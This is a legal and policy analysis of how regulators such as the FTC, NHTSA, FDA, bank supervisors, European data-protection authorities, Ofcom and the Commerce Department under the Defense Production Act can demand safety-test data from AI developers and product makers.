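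In *LabMD*, the company had fought the order, whereas a company that signs a consent order waives its right to appeal. But Boshell argues in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of “Reasonable Security”* that the court's reasoning also casts doubt on existing consent orders, because many use similar language. A company could accept a vague order and then argue, when the FTC tried to enforce it, that nobody could tell what it required. The ruling binds only federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. However, a company can generally appeal an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so an AI developer in San Francisco with customers in Atlanta could appeal there.

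The FTC responded by making its orders more specific. One of the first was the 2019 order against LightYear Dealer Technologies, which sold software to car dealers and had exposed customers' data. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, the order required a detailed security programme with regular independent evaluations, internal assessments and annual certifications. Newer orders also require specific safeguards, such as encryption or limits on access to data, and require assessors to identify the evidence they used.

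A similar order for AI would be more likely to survive in court if it named the models, the dangers to test for and the deadlines. An order to "develop models with reasonable safety" would be too vague to enforce, as the LabMD order was. But a specific test can become useless within months if new models all pass it, so the drafters could instead prescribe a procedure. For example, the order could require the developer to write down before each release which dangers it tested for, how, and which stronger tests it rejected. Facebook's order already requires pre-launch reviews that work much like this.

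### Deleting models and testing facial recognition

The FTC has also made companies destroy models, to stop them from benefiting from data they should not have used. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the Facebook data it had collected and any algorithms derived from them. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo-storage company, agreed to delete facial-recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. The company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to a similar requirement in 2022, after the FTC alleged that its diet app had collected children's data without their parents' permission.

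Deleting a model reveals nothing about its abilities, and none of these companies had a frontier model. Deletion would be useful for testing only as a threat. A developer that had trained a model on unlawfully collected data might accept years of outside evaluation to avoid losing an asset that had cost billions of dollars. A court would probably examine a deletion order closely if one company's data made up only a tiny part of the training material.

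The 2023 order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, comes closer to compelled testing of AI. Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, that errors were more common in Black and Asian neighbourhoods, and that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. In one case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

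The FTC's order required Rite Aid to delete the images and the models built from them, and barred it from using facial recognition for security in its shops for five years. Rite Aid would have to test any similar system it used afterwards, both before deployment and at least once a year, under conditions close to those in the shops. The tests had to measure the system's error rate and whether it varied with characteristics such as race and sex. If Rite Aid couldn't control the risks, it had to stop using the system. The order thus required testing and set a condition for deployment, but it covered a retailer's use of a narrow tool, and Rite Aid would have run the tests itself.

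### What an order could require of an AI developer

Suppose a developer advertises that independent experts checked its latest model for hacking abilities before release, and the FTC finds that no such check took place. The claim could be deceptive if it was likely to influence customers. A settlement could combine terms from the Facebook and Rite Aid orders:

- a written review of specified dangers before each release, including the safeguards the developer rejected
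- tests of each new model, and again after major changes
- an outside evaluator, approved by the FTC, who can query the model without its usual refusals
- a report to the FTC before release, certified by the chief executive.

Testing every two years would be too infrequent for companies that release new models every few months, so the tests would have to follow the release schedule. The FTC could add a release hold like the one it proposed for Meta. It might also obtain some access to model weights, because Facebook's duty to give its assessor all relevant material could cover weights if the FTC imposed the same duty on an AI developer. The developer would surely resist that reading, especially if the evaluator then had to give its files to the FTC.

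The FTC needs a plausible violation to seek such an order. It would have to show harm to consumers or a misleading claim, because a dangerous model is not automatically an unfair or deceptive product. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* reports that commentators considered section 5 an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development, which the FTC has not traditionally dealt with. The agency could still investigate a false statement about weapons tests, but it would have a much weaker case against a developer that promised little and disclosed its model's risks.

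The FTC also needs the developer's consent or a win in litigation. If the developer refuses to settle, the remedy must be reasonably related to the violation, as the Supreme Court held in *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946). Misleading subscription charges would be unlikely to justify tests for biological weapons. Litigation is also slow. The FTC filed its complaint against LabMD in 2013 and lost in the appeals court almost five years later, by which time a frontier model would be long obsolete. Each order binds only one company, so the FTC's current investigations of AI developers could at most lead to duties that vary from company to company.

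### The Rytr reversal

A later commission can also cancel an order. Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant, agreed in 2024 to stop offering a tool for generating customer reviews. The FTC had alleged that the tool could produce detailed reviews containing claims unrelated to the user's input. The commission, now under Republican control, cancelled the whole settlement in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* (2025). It cited President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed the FTC to review all its final orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Inside Privacy described the decision, dated 22 December 2025, as the first FTC action to implement the plan.

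The commission's legal reasoning would make some cases against AI developers harder. The original complaint had accused Rytr of giving customers the means to deceive others. The new majority said the complaint didn't show that anyone had published a false review, or that Rytr knew customers were using its tool illegally. It also found no evidence of likely substantial injury, and pointed out that the tool had legitimate uses, such as drafting an honest review. Frontier models have many more legitimate uses than Rytr's tool, so this FTC would probably reject a complaint based only on what criminals might do with such a model.

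The commission said it would continue to hold companies accountable for deceiving consumers about what their AI can do, and cited its January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC could therefore still bring a case over invented or exaggerated safety tests, though the action plan's instruction to review existing orders also applies to orders in such cases. The FTC needed no court's permission to cancel the Rytr order, which had been in force for just over a year and would have lasted 20 years under the usual terms.

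## Sector regulators' demands for AI test data since 2021

An FTC order requires a violation, followed by a settlement or a win in court. Regulators that approve or supervise a product can ask for information much earlier, because the company needs their permission to sell it or already has to report to them. Since 2021 they have obtained crash reports, accuracy tests and engineering records about AI systems, mostly under statutes that predate the technology. But these powers usually cover the finished product and the company that sells it. If the product runs on a frontier model, another company normally owns the model, and the regulator may have no right to question that company.

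### Crash reports from automated vehicles

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, looks for defects after cars are sold and does not approve them beforehand. To help it find defects, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act lets NHTSA order "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". In June 2021 NHTSA used this power to issue a Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or "Level 2" driver assistance. Automated driving systems do all the driving in at least some conditions, while Level 2 systems steer and control speed as a human driver stays attentive.

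The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), was issued in April 2025, took effect on 16 June and runs for three years from the date of issue. It covers crashes in which the system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. The company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. If an automated driving system was on, the company must also report within five days any crash after which a vehicle needed towing, and must report many less serious crashes monthly. The company can't wait to verify an allegation before reporting it. A late, incomplete or false report can bring a penalty of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

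Companies can claim confidentiality for only three items in a crash report: the version of the system, whether the car was operating in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA publishes most of the rest and gives companies no assurance of secrecy. That makes it hard for them to object to publication later, because the Supreme Court emphasized such assurances in *Argus Leader*.

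In May 2026 the order named 106 companies. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimated that they would send 9,574 reports a year, including updates. First reports would cover about 3,700 crashes with driver assistance and 5,400 with automated driving. The agency said the driver-assistance forecast matched the reports it was receiving. In an agency analysis, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) identified 1,493 separate crashes with automated driving switched on.

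The crash counts reported to NHTSA can't show which company's system is safest, because companies do not have to report how far their cars drive. NHTSA also warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. In 2026 the agency rejected proposals to have the reports independently verified or to include near misses, partly because of the extra work for companies. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

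The main enforcement case concerned Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle, which hit her, stopped, then started again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise gave NHTSA a video the next day but left the dragging out of its first two written reports. NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 required Cruise to pay $1.5 million and file reports every 90 days for two years. The reports had to describe software updates, known traffic violations, and the measurements and thresholds Cruise used to decide whether its cars were safe enough to expand the service. These reports were much closer to test data than the crash reports were, but Cruise chose its own benchmarks. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business less than three months after the order, which left little time for it to produce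 results.

Crash reports can also lead regulators to demand test records. In October 2024, such reports led NHTSA to investigate how Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based driver-assistance system, copes with poor visibility. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla handed over an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and in July 2026 the agency demanded the test records, data and internal communications behind it, according to Electrek (2026). Tesla had until 12 August to answer or face daily penalties.

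NHTSA's method depends on companies reporting promptly. In August 2025 it began an audit of Tesla after finding that the company had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. That October, in a letter titled *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA asked when Tesla had learned of each crash and how it searched its own data for others.

NHTSA can also ask questions before a launch. In May 2025, a month before Tesla planned to start a robotaxi service in Austin, the agency asked how the company "plans to evaluate" the technology for public roads, Smart Cities Dive reported. Tesla had to answer but did not need NHTSA's approval to start the service.

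Unlike most sector regulators, NHTSA can deal directly with a software supplier. The order treats driving software, including prototypes, as "motor vehicle equipment", so it can name the company that made the software. A developer whose frontier model steered a car could receive the same order as a carmaker. If the model only answered passengers' questions, its developer would have nothing to report because the model would not be part of the driving system.

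### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stronger position because most medical devices above low risk need its authorisation before sale. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act puts the burden of proof on the company. For an AI device, an application typically includes a description of the software, its known faults, and tests of its accuracy on patients whose data was not used in training. If the FDA finds the evidence insufficient, the company must run more tests or give up on selling the device. The FDA therefore gets much of the evidence that a test order would produce. A company that sells a device without the required authorisation risks seizure of the product, a court injunction or prosecution. After approval, the FDA can inspect the manufacturer, which must also report deaths and serious injuries.

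Because software changes often, Congress in 2022 allowed medical device manufacturers to get some changes approved in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a "predetermined change control plan" describes the planned changes and the performance the device must still achieve. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. This works best for changes the manufacturer makes itself, since updates to another company's model that the device relies on are harder to plan for.

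In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA suggested evaluating medical devices somewhat as medical schools evaluate doctors, first with benchmarks and then with clinical evidence, according to its announcement. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency also asked how manufacturers should detect and assess changes to models they get from others.

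Under one proposal in the paper, a model developer could voluntarily place confidential information about its model in a "master file", which FDA reviewers would consult when a manufacturer applied to sell a device using that model. The file would not amount to approval of the model, and the manufacturer would still have to prove that its device was safe and effective, Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported. The paper is not binding, and Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not address whether the agency already has legal authority for its proposals.

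### A hospital tool built on a frontier model

Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that reads patients' notes and test results and warns staff when someone may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool sends the records to a frontier model on the model developer's servers and turns the answer into an alert. An urgent alarm like this probably counts as a medical device, so the toolmaker must apply to the FDA. Software that only supports a doctor who can check its reasoning may fall outside the agency's authority.

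| Test data | Who holds it | What the FDA can do |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases and false alarms in each patient group | Toolmaker | Require the results before authorising the tool |
| Tests of the toolmaker's own instructions and filters | Toolmaker | Require the results and inspect related files |
| Checks after the developer updates the model | Toolmaker | Require a plan for them, and possibly a new application |
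| The developer's medical benchmarks | Developer | Ask the toolmaker to obtain them, or read a voluntary master file |
| Red-teaming for hacking or weapons | Developer | Very little, because the results say little about sepsis |
| Model weights | Developer | No established way to demand them |

The toolmaker can test the frontier model as much as it likes, but only with a customer's access. If an update doubled the number of false alarms, the toolmaker could measure the change and switch off the tool, but it couldn't see what the developer had changed or whether the developer's own tests had revealed the problem. The FDA can punish the toolmaker for failing to notice the increase, though it would have much more trouble making the developer explain it.

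The FDA could refuse to authorise the tool until it saw the developer's test results, which would give the toolmaker a strong reason to ask for them. A developer that wanted hospital customers might agree, but one that earned little from medicine might rather lose the sale than reveal how it tests its models. The toolmaker could also seek a contractual right to test data and advance notice of updates, but a small company has little bargaining power over a frontier developer.

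The FDA could argue for going further by claiming that a model inside the sepsis tool is a component, since the statute defines a device to include its components. But the definition also depends on intended medical use, and the developer would answer that it sells a general-purpose model. The FDA's quality rules for manufacturers also generally exempt companies that only make components. The developer's general-purpose claim would be much weaker if it advertised the model for diagnosing patients, since it might then be selling a medical device itself.

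### Banks and their suppliers

Bank supervisors can demand AI test data without waiting for an application or an accident. The National Bank Act lets federal examiners investigate all of a national bank's affairs and question its staff under oath, and other statutes give similar powers over most other banks. An examiner can ask for a bank's tests of a model that approves loans, including its error rates and any changes the bank made in response. If a bank refuses or runs its models recklessly, supervisors can issue binding orders and impose fines. The public rarely learns what examiners find, because examination reports are confidential.

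From 2011, under guidance on "model risk", examiners expected banks to have someone independent of a model's builders check it. If the model came from an outside supplier, they also expected the bank to obtain evidence from the supplier of how the model worked and how the supplier had tested it. A supplier had no legal duty to the examiner, but it risked losing the bank's business if it provided nothing. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) says that both banks and service providers relied heavily on this guidance.

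The three main federal bank supervisors replaced the earlier guidance on model risk management on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve expects the new version to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance does not set enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, according to one supervisor's statement in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). It also expressly excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* explains. It therefore covers a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applications, but not a customer-service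 chatbot that runs on a frontier model. By July the supervisors planned to ask for public comment on generative AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

Examiners can still ask a bank about its chatbot because their power to examine comes from statute, not from the guidance. They may also be able to question the chatbot's developer under the Bank Service Company Act, which lets supervisors examine certain services that outside companies perform for a bank, including clerical, accounting and statistical work, as if the bank performed them itself. A developer whose model processed a bank's accounts might fall under the Act, though it could argue that it merely sells access to software. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide that question without deferring to the supervisors. Even if the supervisors won, they could examine the service to the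 bank, which would not obviously include the developer's tests for biological weapons risks.

### Aircraft certification

Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new aircraft design, federal law explicitly requires it to conduct, or have the applicant conduct, "tests the Administrator considers necessary in the interest of safety". Manufacturers pay for the tests they run. They can't sell an aircraft for normal use without approval, so they have a strong reason to cooperate, and the FAA seldom needs to rely on a doctrine such as the exception for closely regulated industries.

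In 2020, after faulty flight-control software contributed to two Boeing 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people, Congress required companies seeking approval for large passenger aircraft to disclose details of any system that can operate a safety-critical function without a command from the pilots, including how it could fail. FAA rules also require an approved manufacturer to let officials inspect products and watch tests at its suppliers' sites, so the manufacturer has to secure this access in its contracts. The FDA could set a similar condition for the sepsis tool, if it has the authority.

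Aviation regulators' powers have little effect on frontier developers because frontier models are not used to control aircraft. Aviation engineers normally have to trace each safety requirement to particular code and tests, which is extremely difficult with a model whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. A developer that wanted to put its model in a flight-control system would have to accept far more testing than any American regulator now requires for a chatbot.

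### Data protection and the Italian case against OpenAI

European data-protection authorities can approach a model's developer directly, because developers usually train on text that contains personal data. Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an authority order a company to provide any information it needs for its work, carry out an audit, and enter premises to examine equipment, subject to national procedure. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An authority could demand tests of whether a model reveals people's private details, but it would struggle to justify demanding tests of hacking ability unless these showed a risk to personal data.

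Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used the GDPR against OpenAI within months of ChatGPT's launch. In March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI made these changes under threat of losing a national market, before any final ruling on whether it had broken the law.

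In November 2024 the Garante decided to fine OpenAI €15 million and order a public information campaign. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a proper legal basis, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled all of it on 18 March 2026. The court ruled only that the Garante lacked jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged violations, according to Advant Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026).

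Under the GDPR, the authority where a company has its main European base normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no base in the EU when the data leaked, but it set one up in Ireland before the Garante fined it. After the judgment, an authority with jurisdiction can still demand a developer's records under Article 58, but a national regulator can spend more than a year investigating a model and then lose the case because the developer has opened an office elsewhere in the EU. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) calls this a structural weakness in European enforcement.

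### Platform regulators and Grok

Platform laws can leave a gap even when the product and the model belong to the same corporate group. The social network X offers its users a version of Grok, a model developed by its sister company xAI. In January 2026, the British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act 2023 after widespread reports that people were using Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children.

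The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 gives Ofcom unusually broad powers to collect information. Ofcom can use an information notice to demand existing records or make a company produce new information. It can also require a platform to run a test or demonstration while officials watch remotely. Withholding the information can be a crime, and Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Ofcom could ask X for its assessment of Grok's risks and make X demonstrate how Grok's safeguards respond to particular requests.

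But Ofcom said that its investigation did not include xAI, and that the Act limited its power over illegal images made with standalone chatbots, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). The Act regulates services where users share or search for content, so it covers X more clearly than a chatbot that someone uses alone. Ofcom may still be able to obtain xAI's records, because it can also send information notices to others who appear to hold information relevant to its work. However, any such notice would have to concern X's duties, so Ofcom could not use it to investigate the model more generally.

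Ofcom also tested Grok without needing the developer's help. In February it announced a "behavioural audit" in which its researchers would use X and Grok through Ofcom's own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). American inspectors may likewise look at whatever the public can see. Such an audit can show what a released product does for an ordinary user, but not how an unreleased model behaves or what the company's internal tests found.

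The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened a separate investigation into both X and xAI (Figueiredo, 2026, *X, X.AI face parallel UK probes over Grok*). Data-protection law allowed it to include xAI, the developer, but its questions must concern personal data. The AI Security Institute has much more experience of testing frontier models than either regulator, but it has no statutory power to compel developers, so it would need xAI's agreement to test the next version of Grok before release.

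The European Commission opened a case against X over Grok in January 2026. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026) explains that the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content. They must also do this before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Commission can demand the assessments, inspect a platform's premises and order access to its databases and algorithms. It can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. Like Ofcom's powers, these apply mainly to the platform rather than the company that built the model.

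The EU passed a new statute, the AI Act, that lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself when the developer's documents are insufficient or when it suspects a systemic risk. The Commission can request access to the model and its source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses such a request. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

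## Defense Production Act reporting demands, 2023 to 2026

The AI Act expressly authorizes the European Commission to demand access to a frontier model. The nearest American equivalent, a duty to report test results to the Commerce Department, was based on one section of the Defense Production Act of 1950 and lasted just under a year. It applied to any company training a large enough model, whatever the model's purpose, so it covered developers that medical and banking regulators can't easily question.

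### The Act and its information power

Three of the Defense Production Act's original seven titles remain in use. Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put those contracts ahead of other work, a power the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026. Title III lets the government pay for more production through loans, purchases and subsidies. In October 2026, for example, President Trump said his administration would use the Act to spend $150 million on raising petrol and diesel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. Title VII contains definitions and general powers, including section 705 on information and section 708 on voluntary agreements between companies.

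Under section 705, the president can obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require reports, make companies keep records, take sworn testimony, and inspect books, records, premises and property. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" for enforcing or administering the Act.

The Act's purpose is "national defense", which covers much more than the armed forces. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the current definition includes energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". A model that could help someone attack a power grid would fit this definition fairly easily.

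Section 705 also requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry in advance, and to make sure that no other agency already has adequate data. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials can't disclose its information unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence. Under *Monsanto*, a company has a stronger claim to compensation if the government breaks a promise of secrecy, but the president's power to allow disclosure makes the promise in Section 705 weaker than the one Monsanto received.

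An official who wilfully breaks the confidentiality rule can face a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, as can anyone who wilfully refuses a demand for information. The fine would not deter a frontier developer, but its executives would take the threat of prison more seriously. The government can also ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, has mostly used section 705 to survey industries that matter to defence. One recent survey covered supply chains in information and communications technology. In November 2026, the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 organisations in additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, to find out what was holding the technology back, according to Newsroom America. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* notes that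 before the Biden administration's order, BIS had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

### What Executive Order 14110 demanded

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or showed an intention to do so. The order defined these as large models, trained on broad data, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Companies had to report on three subjects "on an ongoing basis":

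- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected that training against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how the company protected them
- how the models performed in red-teaming, and what the company had done to reduce the dangers it found.

The order required red-teaming reports to follow testing guidance that NIST had not yet written. Until NIST issued it, companies had to report any red-teaming results they had on four risks: helping non-state actors make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

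Commerce could write its own technical definition of the models covered. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations such as additions or multiplications). This was well above outside estimates for any model then on the market, so the order targeted the next generation. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second.

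Commerce made its first demands by 29 January 2024. It announced on social media that companies had to report "vital information", especially safety test results, but published no rule, notice or questionnaire. The order had cited the Defense Production Act without naming a section. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* inferred from the order's wording and Commerce's later statements that section 705 was the main basis. Because the demands were not public, outsiders could not tell which companies had received them or how fully those companies had answered.

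### A training run of 29 days

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so assume that the developer gets 40 per cent of their theoretical speed:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The developer would therefore cross the threshold about 29 days into training. With half as many chips, it would take about 58 days. A model trained mainly on biological sequences would reach its lower threshold on the full cluster in about 42 minutes. The cluster also exactly meets the separate hardware threshold, because 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations a second have a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. If the chips were in one data centre with fast enough connections, the developer would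 have to report the cluster even if it never trained a large model on it.

For the 29-day run, the developer would have had to report:

- its plan for the run, and then its progress
- the physical and digital security around the training
- who owned and held the finished weights, and how they were protected
- the results of any red-teaming it had done, including on the four named dangers
- the safeguards it had added in response
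- the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

The developer would not have had to give Commerce the weights, let officials query the model, or delay its release. It also would not have had to report a model whose training stopped on day 28, unless Commerce changed the threshold. A count of operations is easy to check in advance, which suits a duty that starts before training, but it measures the size of a training run rather than what the model can do.

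### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 11 September 2024, BIS published a proposed rule that would have made the reporting duty part of its regulations on industry surveys. Every quarter, a company would have had to notify BIS if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster above the hardware threshold, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days, and any follow-up questions to answer within seven days. The draft also raised the network speed in the cluster definition from 100 to 300 gigabits a second.

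The questions would have covered the three subjects in Biden's order, plus a broader category of other information about the safety and reliability of these models or about risks to national security. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. It allowed 30 days for public comments, the minimum under the Defense Production Act. The Act exempts its regulations from the usual rulemaking procedure, so BIS could move faster than most agencies.

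BIS had already collected information without a rule, but only from companies it knew to ask. The proposed rule would have required a company that crossed a threshold to report to BIS without being asked. This matters when a new developer can rent enough chips for a large training run without owning a data centre.

Quarterly reports could still have arrived too late to influence a release. Suppose the developer tells BIS in early January that it will start its 29-day run on 1 February. BIS sends its questions a week later, and the answers are due in mid-February, before there is a finished model to test. Training ends in early March. The developer might then test the model for three weeks and release it before the next quarterly report, since nothing in the proposal would have required it to wait. BIS would learn the most important results only after release, unless it asked again.

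President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before BIS had made the rule final. Three days later, he signed an executive order requiring officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or cancel whatever conflicted with the new administration's AI policy. These actions did not affect Section 705, so Commerce could still send developers new questions without a new statute.

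### The dispute over legality

Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups argued that Biden had misused the Act. One critic said the Act "is about production… not restriction". But the order let companies train and release whatever they liked as long as they reported, and section 705 expressly allows the government to collect information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

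The production argument is stronger if it relies on the limits of section 705, which covers only information that helps the government administer the Act. The Act is mostly about contracts, supplies and subsidies. A survey of shipyards helps officials decide which ones need money, but it is less clear what they would do under the Act with a report that a model gives good advice on growing a pathogen.

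In its proposal, BIS argued that makers of military equipment and other industries essential to defence were coming to rely on these models. It said the government therefore needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure, and whether it had to act to make sure that industry could supply them. This is a good reason to ask about stolen weights or vulnerability to hackers, but a weaker one to ask about pathogens. For those questions, the government would have to rely more on the Act's definition of national defence, which includes homeland security and emergency preparedness.

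Critics also said that AI was not a national emergency, but this is probably their weakest argument because section 705 doesn't require one. Even Title I, which is far more intrusive, currently requires only that the president consider its use necessary or appropriate for the national defence and, in some cases, make findings about scarcity. The DPA Modernization Act, a bill now before Congress, would limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. The Congressional Research Service's account of the bill lists no similar limit for section 705.

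The objection to permanent reporting has more historical support, because BIS's earlier surveys recorded an industry's condition at one time, whereas Biden's order required reports indefinitely. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data on industry would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in businesses. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* treats this as a sign that Biden's use of the power was unusually aggressive, though Bush's remark has no legal force. But Bush was objecting to the collection of industrial data in general, so his remark applies as much to the 3D-printing survey as to the AI reports, and the government kept running industry surveys for the next three decades.

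The government could reply that section 705 sets no time limit for reports and lets the president require "the keeping of such records", which suggests that a reporting duty can be ongoing. It could also cite *Morton Salt* for the point that an agency doesn't lose a power by not using it. A judge might still ask why BIS needed new answers every quarter. The speed of AI development is a fair explanation, since reports from early 2024 would have missed every model trained later that year.

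*Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine would probably have helped developers less. Section 705 expressly gives the president discretion, and requiring 15 companies to answer questions is a modest assertion of power. Developers could also have objected under the First Amendment to being forced to speak.

No court ruled on whether these demands were lawful. Companies had little reason to sue in 2024 because the largest had already promised the White House they would test their models and share information about risks, and suing over a confidential questionnaire would have looked bad. After the revocation, there was nothing left to sue over. On the text alone, the demand for existing results would probably have survived a challenge in some form. The broad fourth subject and the indefinite duration were most at risk of being struck down.

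### Tests that a developer has not run

Biden's order covered tests a company had already conducted, but section 705 might support broader demands. Surveys under that section already require some new work. For example, a manufacturer may have to calculate how quickly it could double its output, a figure not in any of its documents. BIS could similarly make a developer compare the results of several tests, estimate how much computing power an attacker would need to retrain the model, or explain under oath why it had not tested for biological risks. The last demand could be quite effective in getting companies to test, because few executives would want to sign a statement that their company had never done so.

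An order to run a new experiment would be harder to defend. The government could argue that "or otherwise" is broad enough to cover it, but those words describe how the president may obtain information and don't clearly let him make a company create it. Congress has written testing powers explicitly elsewhere, as it did for the FAA in aviation law. Section 705 has no comparable wording, and it doesn't specify who would pay. *Loper Bright* arose from a similar gap, though the Supreme Court didn't decide whether the herring boats had to pay for their observers.

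The government's best argument for model access rests on its power to inspect "premises or property". A model is a company's property, and typing questions into it is arguably a way of inspecting it. If the developer refused, BIS would probably need a warrant under *Barlow's*. Enforcement would also be difficult, because section 705 lets a court order someone who disobeys a subpoena to give testimony or produce documents, but does not mention inspections. Prosecution would remain possible in principle, although after *Patel* the government could not punish a developer merely for insisting on review by a neutral decision-maker before complying.

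The rule against collecting data that another agency already has could also make it harder for BIS to demand test results. A developer that had taken part in CAISI's voluntary tests could tell BIS to get the results from CAISI, which belongs to the same department. BIS would then have to show that those results were inadequate, for instance because they covered an earlier version of the model. This argument would not help a company that had refused voluntary testing.

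Access to model weights is the most doubtful demand. If weights count as records, section 705 lets a company keep the originals at its own premises by supplying a certified copy or by agreeing with the government on what the records contain. The first option gives away what the developer wants to protect. The second is more attractive, since the two sides could agree on a written description of the model's abilities, but the government would not get the model itself. Ball and Frazier's doubts about using the Act to compel disclosure of a model are most persuasive here. Officials cannot use section 705 to hold back a release, because nothing in it lets them forbid a product.

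### Voluntary agreements under section 708

Title VII also lets the government organise testing without compelling it. Rival companies that agree on how to run their businesses risk breaking antitrust law, which can discourage them from cooperating even on safety. Under section 708, the president can bring companies together to write a voluntary agreement that helps the national defence. A company sued or prosecuted under antitrust law for something it did to carry out an approved agreement can use the agreement as a defence.

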